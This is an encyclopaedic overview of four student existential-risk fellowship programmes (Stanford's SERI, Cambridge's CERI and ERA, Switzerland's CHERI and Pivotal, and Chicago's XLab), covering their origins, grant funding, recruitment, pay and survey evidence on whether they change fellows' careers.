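# University existential-risk initiatives: SERI, CERI, CHERI and UChicago XLab

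## Where the four programmes came from, who paid for them and what they became

University existential-risk initiatives are small programmes that bring students into research on disasters that could end human civilisation or ruin it for good. Organisers call such a programme an "existential risk initiative", or ERI. Four of them started between 2020 and 2022: the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) and the Chicago School of Existential Risk, now the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). Each became known for a summer research fellowship, a paid programme of 8 to 12 weeks in which a student carries out a project with a mentor. Only Stanford's fellowship has kept its original name.

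### Existential risk, effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. Stephen Luby, the Stanford epidemiologist who co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), described the worst cases short of extinction in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). In these cases, humanity loses its science and art, most people can no longer read, and there is no hope of recovery. In practice, the programmes use the two terms loosely. SERI treats them as synonyms in its notice for summer 2026, so a programme's choice of term doesn't reliably indicate which projects it will accept.

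Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time, and to act on the answer. Its student groups at many universities put much of their effort into steering members towards careers in which they might do an unusual amount of good. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who led the Stanford group in 2020, told The Stanford Daily that concern with extinction follows naturally from the movement's wish to make the future go well. The reasoning is that a catastrophe from which humanity never recovered would harm both the people alive at the time and everyone who might have lived after them.

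Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, but made all its grants to the four programmes under the old name. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, publishes many of the same grants on its own site, sometimes with different labels. For a May 2023 grant to XLab to bring more people into the field, Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* gives the focus area as growing the "EA community", while Open Philanthropy gives it as growing the community of people working on global catastrophic risk.

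### SERI at Stanford

SERI grew out of a course, "Preventing Human Extinction", which Luby and Paul Edwards, a scholar of climate science and computing, first taught in spring 2019. Before Edwards moved to Stanford, Luby had written to ask whether he wanted to teach a class on the subject. Edwards had never met him but agreed at once. The course covered nuclear war, climate change, uncontrollable artificial intelligence, and natural and engineered plagues. A year later, about 100 students were taking it.

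The interest led Open Philanthropy and someone from the effective altruism movement to contact Luby, who recalled that the latter was "maybe Kuhan". The newspaper later corrected its article to say that Jeyapragasan had not brought the professors and the funder together. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes a $250,000 grant, dated December 2019, for Luby and Edwards's teaching. SERI launched on 15 May 2020, founded by the two professors and students from Stanford Effective Altruism. Its partners within the university included the Science, Technology and Society programme, Stanford Global Health and the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a security research centre that became its home. For the first summer, SERI planned to support 10 to 20 undergraduate projects with Open Philanthropy's money.

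In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $1.5 million over two years for fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. SERI held a conference that April and ran its summer programme with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then a leading existential-risk research centre. At about this time, Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, written for entrepreneurs who want advice on giving, recommended SERI to donors. The endorsement was hardly independent, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and disclosed that it had received Open Philanthropy grants. Its report also shows that SERI's position at Stanford was fragile. Edwards had no tenured post and depended on grants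 and gifts, and CISAC was looking for about $100,000 a year towards his salary and the same amount for a postdoctoral fellow.

SERI also started the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, which outgrew it. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) described a six-week trial of the programme in which Hubinger, an alignment researcher, did all the mentoring. He picked existing research posts, and each participant wrote a clearer and longer version of one. In spring 2022 SERI opened applications for another round, promising established mentors and an academic community in Berkeley (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, 2022). MATS later separated from Stanford, and Open Philanthropy made its grant for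 the winter 2024–25 cohort to an organisation called MATS Research.

Stanford's remaining programme is smaller and more local. According to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*, the 2025 programme was open only to Stanford students, and the 2026 notice kept that rule. For 2026, the initiative advertised ten weeks of full-time research, closed applications on 21 March and planned to make offers in mid-April. The university's application system held 164 active applications. The notice gives the dates as 22 June to 28 August 2025, but the year is probably a slip, because those dates run from a Monday to a Friday in 2026 and not in 2025. The 2026 fellowship was well past the planning stage and probably took place, but this is unconfirmed.

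SERI's public events continued. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* gave the programme for a full-day event on 3 April 2026, for which in-person registration was already full. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was to open the day, followed by sessions on weapons of mass destruction, AI and geopolitics, energy, biodefence and public opinion. Russell and the arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller had both taken part in SERI's 2021 conference. Luby was scheduled to close the day, but the programme did not include Edwards.

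### CERI at Cambridge, and ERA

Students and academics at Cambridge founded CERI in April 2021. Students alone ran some of its projects, including an introductory course on existential risk, while a mixture of students and full-time organisers ran the summer fellowship. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), a new nonprofit project, later announced that it would run the fellowship from 2023. CERI would go back to being a student group for people in Cambridge.

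The organisers said they changed the name because they were spending time explaining which of CERI, SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI they were. One reader replied that dropping "Cambridge" would lose them prestige. The organisers answered that the new name left them free to run a programme elsewhere, but they kept "Cambridge" in the title of the 2023 fellowship. ERA has stayed in Cambridge since.

ERA's focus has narrowed to AI, while its location has changed less. Open Philanthropy's January 2023 grant was for students working on existential risks in general. The next was for a summer fellowship on risks from advanced AI, according to grant data compiled in Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*. By 2025 ERA had money for two AI fellowships and a conference (Open Philanthropy, *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*). It ran two more fellowships in 2026, as ERA's *Our Winter 2026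 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* confirm. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* advertised eight weeks from 2 February, and the summer programme ran from 6 July to 11 September. The only part of biosecurity that ERA kept was its overlap with AI, for which it planned an additional summer fellowship over the same ten weeks.

The next round is due to run from 18 January to 26 March 2027. ERA offers three tracks (ERA, 2026). Technical AI safety is research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI governance covers the rules and institutions that should control AI. Technical AI governance supplies the engineering those rules need, such as ways to check that developers comply.

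CERI, a student group, and ERA, a nonprofit fellowship provider, are separate from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre of the university, though newcomers easily confuse them with it. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012, nine years before CERI began. CSER employs researchers and awards a degree. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) describes a one-year master's programme with about 30 students from 14 countries in its first cohort, and plans for a PhD programme in autumn 2027.

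### CHERI in Switzerland, and Pivotal Research

CHERI was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, the movement's national organisation, rather than of a university. The organisation wanted to use the country's strong universities and its students' interest in catastrophic risk. Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's *Goals* (2021) described the project as similar to existing initiatives in the United States and Britain. The exact founding date is uncertain, but the year was almost certainly 2021, since Pivotal Research (2024) counted its 2024 fellowship as the fourth and the programme ran in the summer.

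In 2023 the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative held an eight-week fellowship in Geneva and hoped for projects on governance, because it had close ties to policy organisations in the field. In 2024, under its new name, Pivotal Research, it moved the fellowship to London and extended it to nine weeks. The fellowship that year covered technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* lists a further grant in November 2024 for "fellowship programs".

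Pivotal's status in 2026 is less clear than that of the other three, and it may or may not have run a cohort that year. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Pivotal Research*, last edited in January 2025, still placed the fellowship in London and named AI and biotechnology as the organisation's main concerns.

### XLab at Chicago

XLab grew out of a lecture course and a student movement. In spring 2021 the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World" to more than 75 undergraduates. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*, the course was a proving ground for a laboratory Holz was still planning. Meanwhile the university's effective altruism group advertised the Chicago School of Existential Risk on its website as a 12-week summer fellowship on AI and biosecurity, without naming any founders. In June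 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the university $207,000 for the fellowship.

By May 2023 the funder was describing the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) as "formerly known as the Chicago School of Existential Risk". The magazine article, also from 2023, describes the laboratory as still being planned. Both accounts could be right if the students' fellowship came first and then took the name of the laboratory that Holz was planning. It is unclear who set up the Chicago School. XLab's faculty lead is Holz, whom the University of Chicago's *Daniel Holz* describes as its founding director. The laboratory is in the Physical Sciences Division, under the Enrico Fermi Institute.

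Because of that position, XLab has academic ambitions that ERA and Pivotal do not share. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, supported XLab in 2023, when the stated aim was to eventually offer a minor in existential risk studies. Holz told Physics Today in 2026 that he wanted to create a new discipline, and that more than 100 students had taken part in the summer programme since 2022.

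XLab announced two programmes for summer 2026. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* (Roe, 2026) describes the Summer Research Fellowship as ten weeks on campus, from 15 June to 22 August, for 15 to 20 people working on AI safety and security, nuclear security or the overlap between them. Each fellow chooses a question, argues for its importance, picks the methods and produces a substantial piece of writing. A mentor advises but does not set the direction. The other programme, the Second Look Fellowship, is part of a project that replicates published AI safety research. The project was still new in early 2026, when Roe was advertising for a full-time co-founder.

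### The grants

Open Philanthropy later revised several of its published grant figures. In April 2025 it cut the 2023 ERA grant from £815,760 to £661,720. It also cut the 2024 grant to £611,738, from the £809,000 given in its *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy gave no reason, but both summers were long over by then, so the cuts look like adjustments for unspent money. The table uses the revised amounts.

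Some dates conflict as well. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates the $210,000 grant for SERI's stipends to May 2021, but Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* dates it to March 2021. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2024)* dates XLab's 2024 grant to April, while Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* dates it to June. The dates in several other rows come from descriptions of later grants that mention the earlier ones.

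The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists SERI's smaller backers. The remaining entries come from Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*; Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program* and *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)*; Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023); and untitled grant notices. BERI in the table is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles money and administration for university research groups.

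| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, before SERI's launch | Open Philanthropy | Dec 2019 | $250,000 | Student education on global catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | By June 2022 | $125,000 | Not stated | EA Forum |
| SERI | Effective Altruism Funds | By June 2022 | $60,000 | Not stated | EA Forum |
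| SERI | Open Philanthropy | Jan 2021 | $1,500,000 | Two years of student education, fellowships and faculty support | Good Ventures |
| BERI, for SERI | Open Philanthropy | Mar 2021 | $210,000 | Fellowship stipends | Good Ventures |
| BERI, for SERI | Open Philanthropy | June 2022 | $400,000 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI | Open Philanthropy | After Jan 2021 | $630,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
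| CERI | Open Philanthropy | Mar 2022 | $509,543 | Summer research programme | Good Ventures |
| ERA | Open Philanthropy | Jan 2023 | £661,720 (about $822,620) | Fellowship on existential risks | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | Open Philanthropy | Apr 2024 | £611,738 (about $767,585) | Summer fellowship on AI risks | Longterm Wiki |
| ERA | Open Philanthropy | After Apr 2024 | £1,876,458 (about $2,344,072) | Two AI fellowships and a conference | Open Philanthropy |
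| CHERI | Open Philanthropy | May 2023 | $286,500 (two grants) | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| Pivotal Research | Open Philanthropy | Mar 2024 | CHF 354,860 (about $395,608) | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
| Pivotal Research | Open Philanthropy | Nov 2024 | £686,000 (about $866,446) | Fellowship programmes | Good Ventures |
| Chicago School of Existential Risk | Open Philanthropy | June 2022 | $207,000 | Fellowship, over 18 months | Open Philanthropy |
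| XLab | Open Philanthropy | May 2023 | $285,000 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
| XLab | Future of Life Institute | July 2023 | $380,000 | Postdoctoral fellowship, courses and summer fellowship | Future of Life Institute |
| XLab | Open Philanthropy | Apr or June 2024 | $301,800 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
| University of Chicago and BERI, for XLab | Open Philanthropy | May 2025 | $380,800 (two grants) | Student research on AI and other existential risks | Good Ventures |

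Open Philanthropy's listed grants add up to about $10.2 million, some 95% of the total. About $4.4 million of that went to CERI and ERA, $3 million to SERI, $1.5 million to CHERI and Pivotal, and $1.2 million to XLab. The 95% probably overstates how much the programmes depended on Open Philanthropy, because it published its grants and universities rarely publish what they contribute in salaries and offices. XLab has the most visible second funder, the Future of Life Institute, whose grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's of the same year.

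The table excludes MATS, an AI alignment programme that received nearly $6.5 million from Open Philanthropy for its first four cohorts, more than twice what the same funder gave for all of SERI's own work. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first cohort and, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, $1,008,127 for the second. The third cohort received $2,047,268 through BERI and $1,538,000 through a charity called AI Safety Support. The fourth received $428,942 through BERI and $1,240,840 through AI Safety Support.

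The table also omits any funding for CHERI's first two summers and CERI's first year. It lists no grant earmarked for the 2026 programmes at Stanford, Cambridge or Chicago, or for anything at Pivotal after November 2024. The Cambridge figures may also be incomplete. Open Philanthropy's support for CERI had reached nearly $750,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, which is about $240,000 more than the one CERI grant in the table. Either a grant is missing or the funder later reduced that one too.

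### In what sense they are a network

The four programmes have no common owner. SERI belongs to a security centre, XLab belongs to a physics institute, ERA is a nonprofit project, and Pivotal began inside a national effective altruism organisation. Nothing in their announcements or their funder's grant notices suggests a shared board. The Cambridge, Swiss and Chicago fellowships all changed their names, with no sign that they needed the other programmes' consent.

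The four programmes are loosely connected. All received funding from Open Philanthropy and adopted much the same format, in which fellows spent a summer working on a project with a mentor. CHERI's founders had the American and British examples in mind when they began. BERI handled funds for both SERI and XLab. The programmes also draw on some of the same mentors, who are in short supply; ERA wrote in 2026 that "only a handful of mentors and organisations" were working on its mission. In summer 2022 SERI, CERI and CHERI gave their fellows a shared questionnaire, the Joint ERI Survey. XLab did not take part.

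## How the fellowships recruit and train students, and the case for them

In the early years, most students probably heard of these fellowships through the effective altruism movement. In 2022 SERI and CERI advertised on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. SERI also recruited at the movement's conferences in London and Boston, and CERI and CHERI posted in the movement's group chats. CHERI reached further outside the movement through notices in Swiss university newsletters. CHERI's founder, Naomi Nederlof, said most of its applicants who were new to existential risk had come through those newsletters.

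Later, the University of Chicago's graduate office also advertised XLab's 2025 fellowship, and Harvard University's careers service listed Pivotal's for early 2026. The movement still used its own channels, including an opportunities board that advertised XLab's latest round in *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*.

Pivotal's seventh cohort worked in London from 9 February to 10 April 2026, and it then recruited for another, due to start on 29 June. It also pays for recommendations. In 2024 it offered $100 for suggesting a candidate whom it then contacted and accepted, and by 2026 the reward for a successful recommendation was $1,000. Pivotal accepts only about 3% of applicants, so it evidently has plenty of applications and is paying to find stronger ones.

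### Applying and finding a mentor

In 2020, SERI required applicants to find a mentor and write a project proposal before they could compete for a $7,500 stipend, The Stanford Daily reported. Scores of applicants did so, most often proposing projects on climate change.

SERI opened the programme to students worldwide in 2021 and ran it online. In a guide for applicants, probably from that round, SERI asked for a proposal of under 500 words with a research question, a method, an argument that the work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. Relevance to a dangerous subject was not enough. A study of the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) was within scope, but a study of climate change and health in California was not. The question of which government policies would best reduce pandemic risk was too large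 for ten weeks. For background, SERI recommended an article by 80,000 Hours, the effective altruism movement's careers organisation, and *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord.

By 2022 SERI had replaced the proposal with short written answers, and *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) gave applicants an estimate of one to four hours' work. CERI set essay questions that took about two hours. Nandini Shiralkar, CERI's founder, said the form was also meant to help applicants explore the field, and several reported learning something from it. That matters because most applicants received nothing from the programme beyond the form. CERI turned away more than 600 people that year, who together would have spent about 1,250 hours on their essays.

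The programmes also differ in who finds the mentor. In 2022 staff at SERI, CERI and CHERI matched students with mentors, and ERA's staff still do so after admission. Since 2025, Pivotal's students have instead applied to particular mentors who have already decided what they want to supervise. XLab's 2026 fellows had to identify and approach experts themselves, with help from staff. Pivotal's method makes a project more likely to be manageable from the first day, while XLab's gives students more practice at choosing a question, which is a large part of a researcher's job.

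### The three programmes of summer 2022

Summer 2022 is the easiest year to compare because SERI, CHERI and CERI supplied details of their programmes for the Joint ERI Survey. Some of those details describe plans from the start of the summer.

| | SERI | CHERI | CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 325 | About 80 | About 650 |
| Participants | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Participants as a share of applications | About 10% | About 26% | About 4% |
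| Length | 10 weeks, from 13 June | 8 weeks, from 4 July | 10 weeks, from 4 July |
| Location | Berkeley or remote, with one week together | Mostly remote, with at least one week and one weekend together | Cambridge, with a shared office and college rooms |
| Stipend | $7,500 | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | £5,600 (about $7,060) |
| Other support | Travel and accommodation for in-person fellows | Travel and accommodation for the in-person event | Travel, accommodation and food |
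| Selection | Short written answers, then an interview | One-page project or five possible questions, then an interview and a reasoning survey with a small essay | Essay questions marked blind by two people, then an interview |
| Advertising | EA Forum, EA conferences, individual approaches | EA group chats, personal messages, SERI's conference, university newsletters | EA Forum, EA group chats, about £500 of LinkedIn and Facebook advertising |

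The figures for SERI's in-person and remote fellows conflict. One count is 12 in person and 21 remote, which matches the total of 33. The other is 11 and 17, which is five short of the total and may reflect an earlier plan. Some fellows had to take part remotely because SERI could not help with visas and offered international applicants only the remote version.

SERI and CHERI both paid fellows about $750 a week, after CHERI raised its original offer to match SERI and CERI. CERI paid slightly less per week but also covered food and housing for the whole summer.

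### Newcomers or committed students

CHERI deliberately gave some of its 2022 places to people who knew little about existential risk or effective altruism. Nederlof saw this as a riskier choice with a larger possible benefit. A student who was already committed to the field might well have found a similar place elsewhere, so the fellowship would have made little difference to them. A newcomer was less likely to stay in the field, but if one did, CHERI could claim more of the credit.

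The Chicago fellowship went further that summer, advertising only to the university's own students, and about two thirds of its fellows were new to the subject. The next year, *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* (2023) invited students with any amount of previous exposure and did not require a finished proposal. In 2024 XLab reassured hesitant applicants that earlier fellows had done very well despite limited experience.

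By 2026 XLab's ideal applicant was instead someone who had "demonstrated commitment to a career" in AI safety or nuclear security, knew the field's open questions and could work independently. XLab expected fellows with technical projects to have completed ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, or something similar. It still encouraged people who doubted they were ready, but now it meant people who already knew the field.

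ERA has moved in a similar direction. In 2022 CERI particularly encouraged undergraduates. ERA's *About the Fellowship* sets no formal requirement beyond a minimum age of 18, but it lists researchers, professionals and others with specialist knowledge as likely to benefit. Of the programmes still running, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's is the most clearly designed for students. In 2026 it accepted applicants from first-year undergraduates to master's students, but only from Stanford, so beginners at other universities have fewer options than in 2022.

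### The weeks of research

ERA's 2023 programme shows what fellows do besides their own projects. The eight weeks opened with two days of talks on the history, ethics, governance and methods of existential-risk research. Some of the fellows had never worked in the field. Over the summer ERA held 34 speaker events, as well as discussion groups and a trip to Oxford. Paul Edwards of SERI spoke on climate change and Rose Gottemoeller on negotiation. Another speaker was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that believing the risks to be very high can weaken the case for trying to reduce them. Staff told fellows that ERA had no official line on most questions and did not expect them to support effective altruism.

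The programme's fellows complained that they learned of events too late, and its organisers admitted that the training in research methods had been rather unsuccessful. One difficulty was that a mathematical project on AI and a study of treaties need different skills.

Much of the teaching takes place in comments on drafts. In summer 2022 one organiser helped lead CERI while running SERI's nuclear projects, and gave fellows in both programmes similar advice, which was to contact their intended readers early, spend five minutes listing objections without answering them, and work out who would act on their findings. The organiser thought junior researchers were more likely to read for too long than to start writing too soon.

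CERI's 2022 fellows presented their work at a symposium on 5 September. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied whether companies that make DNA to order can detect requests for dangerous sequences. By December they had produced a policy briefing and were preparing a review paper, according to CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022). Peter Rautenbach wrote a report on how flaws in machine learning could increase the risk of accidental use of nuclear weapons. Some recordings of the talks are unavailable, in certain cases because they contain information that someone could misuse.

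CERI's call for applicants gave reducing existential risk as the main goal and learning as a secondary one. After the summer, however, *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* described the programme as more about training fellows for later careers than about the direct effect of their projects. The later account is more plausible for a ten-week programme for beginners.

Some fellows continue their work after the fellowship ends. ERA offers its top fellows full-time, funded positions of six months or more. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months, and in one recent cohort it accepted about 90% of the applications for them. XLab may keep fellows on as affiliate researchers.

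### Pay and conditions

XLab's 2026 fellows received $10,000, a dormitory room, a full dining-hall meal plan and money for weekday lunches. Those with technical projects also got $4,000 for computing and access to AI models. Each fellow had a desk in a shared workspace and regular one-on-one meetings with a research manager. XLab also planned workshops on forecasting, open-source intelligence (research using publicly available information) and the research process, along with peer review, social events and question-and-answer sessions with researchers and policy practitioners.

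In return, fellows had to treat the programme as their main commitment. XLab did not allow a full course load or substantial hours in another job or laboratory unless the work was directly relevant to the project. By the end, each fellow had to deliver a journal article, workshop submission, white paper or equivalent. Applicants needed permission to work in the United States. International students already studying there could have this permission, but XLab could not sponsor visas. It asked people to spend no more than three hours applying and estimated that it would take half an hour for those who already had a proposal.

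XLab's stipend for fellows living on campus was $7,000 in 2023 and $7,500 in 2024 and 2025, then rose by a third in 2026. Stanford's rose from $7,500 in 2020 to $8,000 in 2026, well behind inflation. ERA now pays £10,000 for ten weeks, compared with the £5,600 CERI paid in 2022, but it no longer lists accommodation as a benefit, so fellows may spend much of the increase on rent. Pivotal's early 2026 fellows received £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks, plus meals and help with travel, housing and computing costs.

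### The backers' case

The first argument for spending this money on students is that too few people work on existential risks. Founders Pledge recommended SERI partly because there are many such risks and few organisations working on them. If so, one more capable researcher makes more difference here than in a crowded field, and an early donor can do a lot to shape a young programme. In 2023, funders and other organisers also gave ERA the impression that the field was short of talent.

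XLab argued in 2026 that the extra researchers could be students. Specialists have not yet agreed on the basic problems of AI safety, and XLab considers the literature so shallow that a dedicated junior researcher can reach its frontier within months. Very few people understand both AI and nuclear security. XLab also argues that experts on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons have paid too little attention to what would follow an explosion, including nuclear winter and civil defence. A student who works on one of these gaps might contribute something new in a summer, which would be much harder in an older science.

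This argument works best for fellows who arrive prepared. If reaching the frontier takes months, a beginner will spend most of a ten-week fellowship getting there. XLab's stricter entry requirements therefore fit its reasoning, but they exclude the newcomers whose plans a fellowship might change most.

Founders Pledge also valued Stanford's name. A respected university gives an unusual subject credibility and can attract eminent speakers, and a successful programme there might persuade rival universities to start their own. CISAC, where SERI was based, also had links to government, as its former co-director Colin Kahl was then a senior official at the US Defense Department. Founders Pledge hoped that a prestigious postdoctoral post would make applied work on catastrophic risks more respectable among academics, who often regard it as undemanding. These advantages also apply to XLab, but less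 to ERA and Pivotal, which are not part of a university.

A paid summer also lets students find out whether research suits them without committing years to a doctorate. Someone who learns in ten weeks that it is a poor fit has lost little, and the stipend makes this possible for students who need to earn money. ERA regards a well-informed decision to leave as a good result, but it also recognised that organisers who count both staying and leaving as success may simply be rationalising whatever happens.

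ERA received more than 600 applications in 2023, about 25 for every place. This is better evidence that students wanted the fellowship than that the field needed it, although ERA took it as evidence of need. Since there were already plenty of candidates, another fellowship would help only if it could find mentors who were not already working with the existing ones.

Founders Pledge found it "plausible" that SERI would lead students to devote all or part of their careers to existential risks, but warned that the effect would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure. An undergraduate who becomes interested in the subject through SERI may not be able to influence anything for many years, and by then SERI will be one of many influences on their career. In 2023, when ERA was running its third summer programme, it rated its confidence that fellows would stay in existential-risk research as low.

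## Whether the fellowships change careers

Supporters of the fellowships believe they bring more people into a field that has too few. Some sceptics say the programmes mostly admit students who were already heading for the field, and so deserve little credit for their later careers. Others think the programmes train more junior researchers than employers can take on. Both doubts concern the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. The most detailed evidence on students' intentions comes from the Joint ERI Survey of summer 2022.

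### The Joint ERI Survey

Representatives of SERI, CERI and CHERI agreed on the questions and put them to fellows at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 participants, 68 answered at least one questionnaire, 50 answered the last and only 20 answered all three. The survey's author had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but did not run the fellowship day to day.

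To encourage frank answers, the organisers had each fellow make up an anonymous code from personal details. Some fellows failed to reproduce their code later, and others happened to choose the same one, so four sets of answers were lost. The author could match first and last answers for only 25 people, about a third of the participants. Fellows who complete voluntary forms are probably keener than the rest, so the results may overstate how committed the whole group was.

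For the main career question, fellows estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average estimate was about 0.8 at the start and had not measurably risen by the end. CHERI's fellows started about one standard deviation below the others and changed their estimates more. Four of them lowered their estimates considerably, but the largest increase was also at CHERI.

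Fellows also described what they would have done if the programme had turned them down, most often an internship outside the field, independent research or study, nothing related to a career, or a job in effective altruism that did not involve existential risk. The fellowships therefore changed what many students did for one summer, even if their long-term plans stayed the same.

Fellows were mostly considering research (often a PhD), technical work on AI alignment, or building the existential-risk and effective altruism communities as their next step. The organisers did not repeat this question at the end, so the answers could not show whether fellows' plans had changed, for example from research to government work.

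The results on skills are harder to interpret. On average, fellows felt no more comfortable about taking on a research project of a year or more, though many became slightly more confident and a few became much less confident. In all three programmes, comfort with starting an organisation or running a large event rose more than comfort with research, although the programmes taught research. Yet fellows rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 on a ten-point scale, where 5 was the gain they would expect from an academic internship of similar length.

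One reader asked how fellows could learn to do research yet feel no readier to do it. The author suggested that fellows might have improved while discovering how hard research is, wanted to believe they had improved, or compared the fellowship with internships they had never done. Mentors' ratings of their students' progress could have helped settle this, but the survey did not include any.

The benefits fellows valued most included networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. Fully remote fellows left with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about ten for everyone else. They expected to stay in touch with two other fellows, while the rest expected to stay in touch with about five. Fellows who met for only part of the summer did about as well as those who spent all of it together, which is useful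 to know for programmes that cannot afford housing. Some of the gap may have other causes, since SERI's international fellows were all remote and may have had fewer contacts to begin with.

### Why the answers hardly moved

The survey's author suggested a ceiling effect, since people who start at 0.8 have little room to go up. Shiralkar thought CERI's large applicant pool might have led it to select people who were already engaged. CHERI had deliberately admitted some people who were not, which helps explain its lower starting point.

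Chicago's fellowship, which had many newcomers, used its own questionnaire. The organiser reported a "dramatic increase" in how important these newcomers considered work on existential risk and how familiar they felt with it. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics, though they had not said so at the start.

This fits the idea that newcomers have more room to change. But the organiser gave no figures, and almost anyone would feel more familiar with a subject after studying it for a summer. An intention formed by the end of an enjoyable programme also may not lead to a five-year career. CHERI's results are another reason for caution, because several of its fellows became less likely to stay.

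### How many careers a fellowship could add

Suppose that 24 fellows, the size of CERI's 2022 cohort, each arrive with a 0.8 chance of an existential-risk career. On average, 19.2 of them would have one anyway. If the fellowship raised every fellow's chance to 1, it would add 4.8 careers. Open Philanthropy granted CERI $509,543 that year. If the grant paid for that summer alone, each added career would cost about $106,000 even in this best case. Raising the chance to 0.85 would add 1.2 careers, at about $425,000 each.

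A group of 24 newcomers whose chance of working in the field rose from 0.3 to 0.5 would also add 4.8 careers, although only half of them would end up in the field. CHERI's bet on less committed applicants rests on this reasoning. The share of alumni who stay in a field is therefore a poor measure of a programme's effect.

The example leaves out much of what a fellowship might do. A fellowship could help someone who was already certain to enter the field enter it a year sooner or do better work there. A fellow who learns that research is a bad fit might take a more suitable job, which would count as a loss in the example if the job were in another field.

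The starting figure is uncertain too. Fellows first answered after being admitted, and a paid place with a mentor may have made such a career seem more likely. If admission had already raised their estimates from 0.6 to 0.8, the programme would have added 4.8 expected careers before the first questionnaire. Students may also be overconfident. If their real chance was nearer 0.5, the fellowship could have raised it by far more than their answers implied. Some might also have lost interest if they had spent the summer elsewhere, so the fellowship may have helped even if their estimates stayed at 0.8.

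### What happened to later fellows

ERA's 2023 evaluation also relied on fellows' own ratings, which averaged 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they gained and 7.1 for research skills. Many considered contact with other fellows the most important part of the programme. The organisers planned events to introduce fellows to outside researchers, but most did not happen, partly because so many people are away in August. Fellows still made some useful contacts. For example, one speaker invited fellows to get in touch, and several arranged calls that ERA thought very unlikely to have happened otherwise.

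ERA also published accounts of six alumni, warning that they were neither proof of impact nor a representative sample. The accounts show how hard it is to tell how much credit the fellowship deserves. Iyngkarran Kumar thought it "highly likely" that he would not have had his next job, forecasting the effects of advanced AI, without the fellowship. But he had already spent most of two years studying AI risk and organised a reading group on it. The fellowship may well have got him that job without being the reason he entered the field.

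Sarah Weiler's account is clearer evidence of a more limited effect. After her project on nuclear risk, staff from CSER and another organisation invited her to join a study that she thought she would almost certainly have missed otherwise. But her main job was as a data scientist at the European Commission, working on the risk of conflict within countries.

By late 2026, ERA reported on its *Alumni outcomes* page that it had supported more than 200 fellows, and it named 27 who were working to reduce risks from advanced AI. The 27 include three at the UK government's AI Security Institute and one at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. ERA presents them as a selection, so 27 out of 200 is not a placement rate, and the page does not give one.

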